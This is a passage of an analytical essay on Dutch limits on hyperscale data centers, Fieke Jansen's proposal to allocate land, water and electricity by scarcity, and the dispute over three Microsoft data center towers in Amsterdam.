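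The freeze did not apply in two municipalities, Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland. Het Hogeland includes the port of Eemshaven, in the northern province of Groningen. De Jonge explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister voor Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening* (2022) that national planning policy already named Middenmeer and Eemshaven as possible locations.

He renewed the freeze twice because the permanent rules were not ready, and reduced the exempt areas each time. From November 2022, Staatscourant's *Voorbereidingsbesluit hyperscale datacentra* (2022) limited the exemption in Hollands Kroon to the Agriport business park and B1, and the exemption in Het Hogeland to the former municipality of Eemsmond. From August 2023, Staatscourant's *Voorbereidingsbesluit hyperscale datacentra* (2023) limited the Het Hogeland exemption to Eemshaven and its surroundings.

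The permanent instruction rule took effect on 1 January 2024. Under Staatsblad's *Besluit van 20 december 2023, houdende wijziging van Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2023), municipalities outside the two areas may not allow a new hyperscale data center in their plans. The government set the thresholds at 70 MW, because sites above roughly that level usually connect directly to the high-voltage grid, and 10 hectares, because a single-story data center of that power needs about that much floor space. The government acknowledges in its explanatory note that a taller building can draw more power on less land and stay outside the rule.

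Municipalities have until 2032 to adapt their plans. The rule binds governments, not companies, so a company could still rely on a municipality's old plan until it was changed. The government therefore announced another preparatory decision to cover the period before the plans change. It also accepted that the state would have to compensate landowners who lose money because of the rule.

Jansen writes that the freeze "excludes" Meta's plan. On the day he announced the freeze, De Jonge also told parliament that it had no consequences for Zeewolde. Zeewolde was never one of the exempt areas, but the council had already adopted its zoning plan, and applications from before 16 February could proceed. In June, however, De Jonge added that nobody could use a building permit for the site while the freeze lasted, so Meta could not have started building. Jansen's statement fairly summarizes what the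 government had said by March 2022, but it makes Meta's position sound safer than it was.

Jansen overlooked the stronger point that the freeze also exempted Hollands Kroon, the other municipality in her essay. The exemption there applied to the place itself, so the freeze did not help residents around Middenmeer.

Jansen's criticism that the ban left the flaws in governance untouched was fair in March 2022 but is now only partly right. The instruction rule corrects the flaw she stresses most, because most municipalities no longer have to decide alone about a hyperscale data center. The government introduced the rule partly to stop municipalities and provinces from competing for these centers. In the two exempt areas, however, the explanatory note leaves the choice entirely to local and provincial authorities, which is the arrangement she objected to. The rule also doesn't address the NFIA's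 recruiting or require a company to reveal its name before a council rezones land for it.

Moving the decision to The Hague did not bring more people into it either. The government's consultation on the draft rule received 15 responses, compared with 105 objections to the rezoning of B1 alone. The association of Dutch municipalities proposed asking which municipalities would want a hyperscale data center, but the government declined because it wanted to decide that nationally.

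### Provincial and municipal limits

Some local governments had acted before the state did. Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, temporarily stopped new data centers in 2019 because it was short of land and electricity. This weakens Jansen's account of municipalities left to deal with a national problem, since at least one used its powers to refuse data centers.

Since 2022, the province of North Holland's data center strategy has allowed new data centers of any substantial size only in Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon. Provincie Noord-Holland's *Datacenterstrategie Noord-Holland 2025-2027* (2025) keeps these clusters, on the grounds that grouping data centers helps the industry and limits the damage to the landscape. It also rules out new hyperscale projects anywhere in the province until the end of 2027, including the part of Hollands Kroon that the national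 rule exempts. The province plans exceptions for smaller data centers outside the clusters if they have local support and relieve the electricity grid.

The clusters have little room left. Amsterdam is releasing only half of its available space until 2030, unless a project clearly serves the city's interests. Haarlemmermeer has filled its current allocation, and companies have taken the last plots at Agriport.

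In July 2026 IO+ reported that Microsoft had bought another 37.5 hectares in Middenmeer, next to the site of a planned high-voltage substation, for about €44 million, or roughly €1.2 million a hectare. That is far more than farmland normally costs, although the zoning plan allows only farming there. Microsoft says it has no concrete building plans, but it has applied for a power connection. This time residents know the company's name before the council has voted on rezoning.

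## Scarcity as a rule for allocating resources, tested on Amsterdam's data center towers

The Dutch bans limit where companies may build large data centers, whatever the servers are for. Since 2024 Jansen has argued for a scarcity approach, in which authorities would treat land, water and energy as limited and also consider a data center's purpose before granting it a share. A dispute over three towers for Microsoft in Amsterdam, in which her lab took part, is a good test of this approach.

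### From growth to scarcity

In 2022 Jansen described conflicts over data centers without proposing a rule for settling them. She didn't propose one in *The problem is growth* (2023) either, but this short chapter on the environmental harms of the internet gave a firmer diagnosis, that the problem may be economic growth rather than inefficiency. Technology companies try to shrink their footprint with efficient buildings, renewable power and offsets, or present computing as a way to clean up farming and transport. Jansen objected that neither response questions growth, and that there is little evidence a business can keep growing without doing more environmental damage. She called for "reduction, limits, and redistribution" but didn't say who should get less. Her examples of alternatives were small, such as Solar Protocol, a network that loads websites from whichever of its solar-powered servers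 is in the sun.

Jansen proposed the rule in January 2024, at a workshop in Brussels that she organized with Corinne Cath, then at Delft University of Technology. *Down with Data Centres* (Jansen and Cath, 2024) reports her proposal that municipalities, national governments and utility companies reconsider whether large amounts of land, water and renewable energy should go to cloud computing and the Metaverse, Meta's project for virtual worlds, or to households and computing in the public interest. The report cites her 2022 essay here. People in the polder had asked why the wind farm's electricity should go to a data center, and under the new rule an authority would have to answer that question before granting the connection.

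Jansen has since applied the idea to internet governance, in the chapter *From growth to scarcity* (2025), and then to AI. In April 2026 she presented her case to a general audience in a lecture recorded on Waag Futurelab's *Staat van het internet 2026 met Fieke Jansen* (2026).

### Why efficiency and green power are not enough

A data center's total electricity use is the electricity per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If a new chip halves the electricity per task, the total falls only if the number of tasks less than doubles. If the number triples, the total rises by half. Economists call an increase in use caused by greater efficiency a rebound effect. When the increase outweighs the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox.

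Jansen believes this is what normally happens. In *What are we sustaining, the internet or the planet?* (2025), a post for PITG, a group of technologists who work on internet standards, she writes that efficiency gains in modern history have increased the total use of natural resources because people reinvest whatever they save. In *Predatory Delay and Other Myths of "Sustainable AI"* (2024), Jansen and Thorne cite Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that does more computing per watt than earlier models but draws considerably more power.

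The chip is a weak example, since one H100 can replace several older chips. Dutch data centers fit the claim better, because their electricity use more than tripled between 2017 and 2025 even as hardware became more efficient. But demand for cloud services and AI might have grown just as fast without the efficiency gains, and consumption would then be even higher. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), a paper on AI's environmental impact, treats the size of the rebound as dependent on how people adapt and use the technology, which engineers can't determine from an algorithm's design. Jansen's general law is therefore too strong. But since total consumption is what matters on a full grid, her rule requires only that efficiency doesn't guarantee a lower total.

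Renewable electricity lowers emissions but, like an offset, doesn't free up cables or farmland. Jansen and Thorne still want continued investment in renewables, longer use of hardware and public reporting of resource use, so the scarcity approach adds to these measures.

In the University of Amsterdam's *From geopolitics to geobacter* (2026), her colleague Niels ten Oever illustrates the change of perspective with three jars of mud. A bacterium in the mud releases electrons as it breaks down organic material, and the lab uses those electrons to make a little electricity. Instead of asking how much energy a device needs, the researchers began asking what they could run on the bacterium alone.

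### What experts proposed

Jansen developed the approach further through more than 20 interviews and three workshops, which she summarized in the slides of a 2025 keynote, *Governing infrastructures*. The workshops were participatory action research, in which participants helped develop the proposals. She and ten Oever also used defamiliarization, a method from literary theory that makes familiar things strange so that people notice what they take for granted. In *Infrastructural Ruptures*, Jansen, ten Oever and colleagues (2025) report that they asked experts to design AI infrastructure for Europe under scarcity.

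According to Jansen, the usual debate assumes that society needs more digital technology and relies on the market for solutions, namely efficiency, renewable energy, and data centers that act as batteries for the grid. Once the experts assumed scarcity, they proposed sorting uses of AI by their value to the public, asking how much computing is needed, and limiting unnecessary AI. They also wanted longer-lasting equipment and investment in new types of computing. Jansen summarizes this approach as "about choice and prioritisation".

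The experts assigned most of this work to the state. Jansen and ten Oever take up the point in their chapter *More Compute for a Burning Planet?* (2026), arguing that the state should use its economic and technological power for the public interest and counter the accumulation of capital in a few hands.

Jansen has a reservation about this result, which she thinks shows "a certain nostalgia" for the Western European welfare state that provided for its citizens and that they trusted to be competent. She welcomes the idea that governing technology is a matter of social justice. But the experts were more interested in redistribution and access than in dismantling what she calls colonial, extractive and exclusionary structures.

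The Dutch disputes suggest a more practical worry, that a stronger state with the same priorities would probably build more data centers. A Dutch government agency helped bring Microsoft to the polder, and the European Commission now wants to triple data center capacity. The experts were imagining a state with different priorities, which would have to come about through elections.

The workshops are good evidence of what specialists propose when asked to assume scarcity. They can't show that the assumption is right, or that the public would rank the uses of AI the same way. Jansen insists on starting from the people affected, so it is a little odd that she developed her rule with experts. Some residents of Middenmeer might have put jobs or the price of land ahead of the purpose of the computing.

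### Three towers for Microsoft

Pure DC, a British company, is building the three Amsterdam towers on the Plimsollweg, in the port area, and Microsoft will use all of their capacity. Each tower is 85 meters high and has a connection capacity of 33 MW, for a total of 99 MW. In April 2026 the housing minister, Boekholt-O'Sullivan, gave the Tweede Kamer (2026) a timeline of the permits. The application for the building permit dates from December 2019, five months into a one-year freeze on data centers in Amsterdam. The regional environmental agency granted the permit on the city's behalf in November 2020, after the freeze had ended, and allowed the towers to exceed the height in the zoning plan. In July 2025 it granted an environmental permit for each tower on the province's behalf. An appeal was still pending in April 2026.

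The three towers together have a built floor area of 2.2 hectares under the national definition, so they are not hyperscale, even though their connection is well above 70 MW. They would therefore have escaped the national ban under a single permit too, and the city granted the building permit more than a year before any national ban existed. This makes it unlikely that Pure DC got around the ban by splitting the project into three towers with separate permits, which is what Monterie (2026) writes in *Bouw Amsterdams Microsoft-datacenter verstoord*. A more serious problem for the ban is that, according to the minister's answer to another question, the same towers would still be allowed if the developer applied today.

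In January, Pieter Grinwis, a member of parliament for the Christian Union, had proposed counting a data center as hyperscale if it exceeds either threshold, instead of both, according to the transcript *Vragen Grinwis*. Keijzer, then the housing minister, said this was worth considering but left it to her successor. The change would close the gap for tall buildings, as long as officials add up the power of towers on one site. Parliament has since adopted a motion by Grinwis, and the government is studying whether it needs further rules.

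#### The letter and the household comparison

On 10 December 2025, the legal foundation PILP wrote to the authorities on behalf of five organizations: Jansen's critical infrastructure lab, Leitmotiv, Advocates for the Future, Bits of Freedom and DeGoedeZaak. They objected that the towers would take so much grid capacity that homes and other businesses could not connect. They called the project speculative and argued that a well-functioning democracy should be able to reconsider earlier decisions. They also sought legal advice on the permits and shared it with city councillors and the provincial executive.

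In the University of Amsterdam interview, Jansen said the towers "could potentially" use as much electricity as all Amsterdam households combined. At full power all year, they would use about 0.87 TWh, by the minister's calculation. The city's households use 0.869 TWh, according to DutchNews' *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre* (2026). If the towers average 45 percent of their capacity, which is Leitmotiv's own assumption for new data centers, they will use about 0.39 TWh, less than half as much as the households. Jansen's "potentially" is therefore important, and campaigners and newspapers can easily drop it.

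She was more careful here than in her 2022 comparison of Zeewolde with Amsterdam.

#### The government's answer

Boekholt-O'Sullivan shared the coalition's concern about the grid and agreed that the towers would leave less space and capacity for homes, schools and health care. But she said the decision was up to the city and the province, and that she knew of no way to change or withdraw the permits unless new environmental law applied. She declined to meet the organizations because the city and province were already going to meet them, and she saw no further lessons in the case.

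Members of the Party for the Animals asked who decided to put an American data center ahead of homes, and when. The minister replied that nobody had, at least not explicitly, because grid operators and their customers sign contracts with each other without a government decision. She didn't know the date of the data center's electricity contract but assumed it was around 2019. Her answer supports Jansen's complaint about governance better than the building permit does, because the city could at least debate the height of the towers, while the grid operator and its customer privately agreed on the use of 99 MW of a public network.

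Protesters from the group Geef Tegengas ("Push back") occupied the building site in June 2026. According to Monterie, they said the project was delaying tens of thousands of homes and accused Microsoft of storing data for the Israeli army and the American immigration police. Monterie reports no link between the protesters and Jansen or her lab. The claim about homes goes further than the evidence. Grinwis had told parliament that the full grid would prevent 30,000 homes from being built in Amsterdam over ten years, but that figure covers all demand on the grid, and Keijzer said it was hard to tell how many of those homes this data center would affect.

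### What the rule would change

Dutch grid operators already ration new capacity by purpose. Since April 2024, rules from the regulator ACM have required them to give certain users, including housing, priority on a congested grid. Commercial data centers do not get priority unless a vital service such as a hospital depends on them. If Pure DC asked for 99 MW today, it would have to wait behind housing, which is what Jansen and Cath wanted when they weighed households against cloud computing.

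However, the rules apply only to new requests, so Pure DC keeps the capacity it contracted before the operator declared congestion. Jansen's approach would have made a difference in Amsterdam only if officials had applied it in 2019, when the grid still appeared to have room. Treating resources as limited from the start has an advantage over a rule that begins when the grid is full, which lets early customers keep whatever they have contracted. But it would have been difficult for the grid operator, which would have had to refuse a paying customer because of a shortage that nobody had yet declared.

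Jansen and Thorne also say that data centers often reserve much more grid capacity than they use, a practice they call "air-booking". Microsoft's oldest site in Middenmeer seems to be an example, since it uses a little over half of what its connection would allow. But that figure is a yearly average, and a data center may need nearly all of its capacity on a hot afternoon or plan to fill up over several years. Where capacity does remain unused for years, taking it back would help others on the waiting list. This would be an easier problem to fix because nobody would have to judge what the servers are doing.

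The timing problem has come up again in southeast Amsterdam, where the American company Equinix plans four 60-meter data center towers. Equinix applied before the city stopped new data centers and extensions in 2025, DutchNews reports. The full campus would use 0.78 TWh of electricity and 1.1 billion liters of water a year, about thirteen times as much water as Microsoft reportedly used in Middenmeer in 2021. The city wants to build 8,000 homes in the same district. The city says withdrawing the permit would expose it to legal action and penalties, and it has instead set conditions, such as using the waste heat for homes.

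Equinix can build only one tower for now, because the national grid operator TenneT can't yet supply power to the other three, and construction of those will not begin until 2036. The power shortage caused a delay that the city could not impose itself. The city now has ten years to decide whether it wants the remaining towers enough to let the permit stand.

#### Legal certainty and compensation

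Keijzer defended the Microsoft permits by arguing that people must be able to rely on a permit even when political opinion changes. A government that withdraws one is liable for damages. Her successor likewise said that any reconsideration by the city or province would raise questions of legal certainty and compensation.

This is a strong objection to applying the scarcity approach to old permits. The same certainty protects a housing developer or a school that already has a contract for electricity, and neither would want an official to reopen it whenever a more deserving user appeared. The public would also have to pay the compensation, which is awkward for a critic of "socializing losses". The coalition is right that a democracy can reconsider its decisions, but it has to compensate permit holders when it does. The objection has little force against new applications, because the applicants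 don't yet have any right they could lose.

#### Competitiveness and digital autonomy

The government rejects the description of data centers as a waste of scarce energy and space. Boekholt-O'Sullivan called sustainable data centers essential to keep the Netherlands and Europe competitive and to protect their digital autonomy, their ability to run digital services without depending on foreign powers. The Dutch Data Center Association warns that billions in investment could go abroad. According to Dutch IT Channel, the association says a permit takes four and a half years on average, compared with ten weeks in 2016, and a grid connection takes up to ten years. Yet even in the association's restrictive scenario, the industry's computing capacity grows by 40 percent, from about 1.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 2.1 in 2031, which hardly suggests that the industry is leaving.

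The minister says the Netherlands needs enough data centers to remain autonomous. But when asked about the country's dependence on Microsoft, she says this dependence results from customers' choice of provider, and that a data center used entirely by Microsoft doesn't change it. If so, the towers don't make the Netherlands more autonomous either. Data centers for European providers might, but a government that wanted those would have to consider who uses the computing, much as Jansen proposes.

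#### Who would judge the computing

Dutch authorities could not currently apply a purpose test to the towers because data center customers have no duty to report what they use the servers for. The minister said the government had no information about Microsoft's plans for the site.

Even with that information, data centers are hard to rank. A single building can hold hospital records, advertising software and an AI model, and the mix can change after the permit is granted. When a data center in Almere caught fire in May 2026, the outage disrupted payments, education, health care and government across the country. Classing it as merely commercial would have been badly wrong. Monterie reports that the Dutch Data Center Association itself wants permits to take more account of a data center's type and customers. The industry therefore doesn't reject every form of ranking, though it presumably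 expects its members to rank well.

A purpose test also gives power to whoever runs it. At the Brussels workshop, Jansen recalled that activists had tried to obstruct surveillance by demanding limits on the water supply of a National Security Agency data center in Utah. The occupiers in Amsterdam likewise objected partly to Microsoft's customers. But a government could use the same test to deny electricity to computing it dislikes, such as an encrypted messaging service.

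Jansen and Thorne argue that affected communities must take part when officials allocate resources. This would help officials judge the local burdens, which the neighbors know best. It is less suited to judging the benefits, because the people who use the computing live all over the country and abroad. Participants in the Brussels workshop also warned that opposition in privileged places pushes data centers toward communities with less influence.

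Authorities can avoid some of the difficulty of ranking uses by setting conditions instead. Social Europe's *Europe's AI revolution runs on public infrastructure* recommends that developers help pay for grid expansion and add renewable generation. But Microsoft can afford such conditions more easily than a school or a small business, and new cables take years to build. While the grid is full, someone still has to decide who waits. The regulator ranks broad groups of users, with housing ahead of commercial data centers, which seems to me easier to defend than ranking what each server computes. This method already achieves a good part of what Jansen wants.
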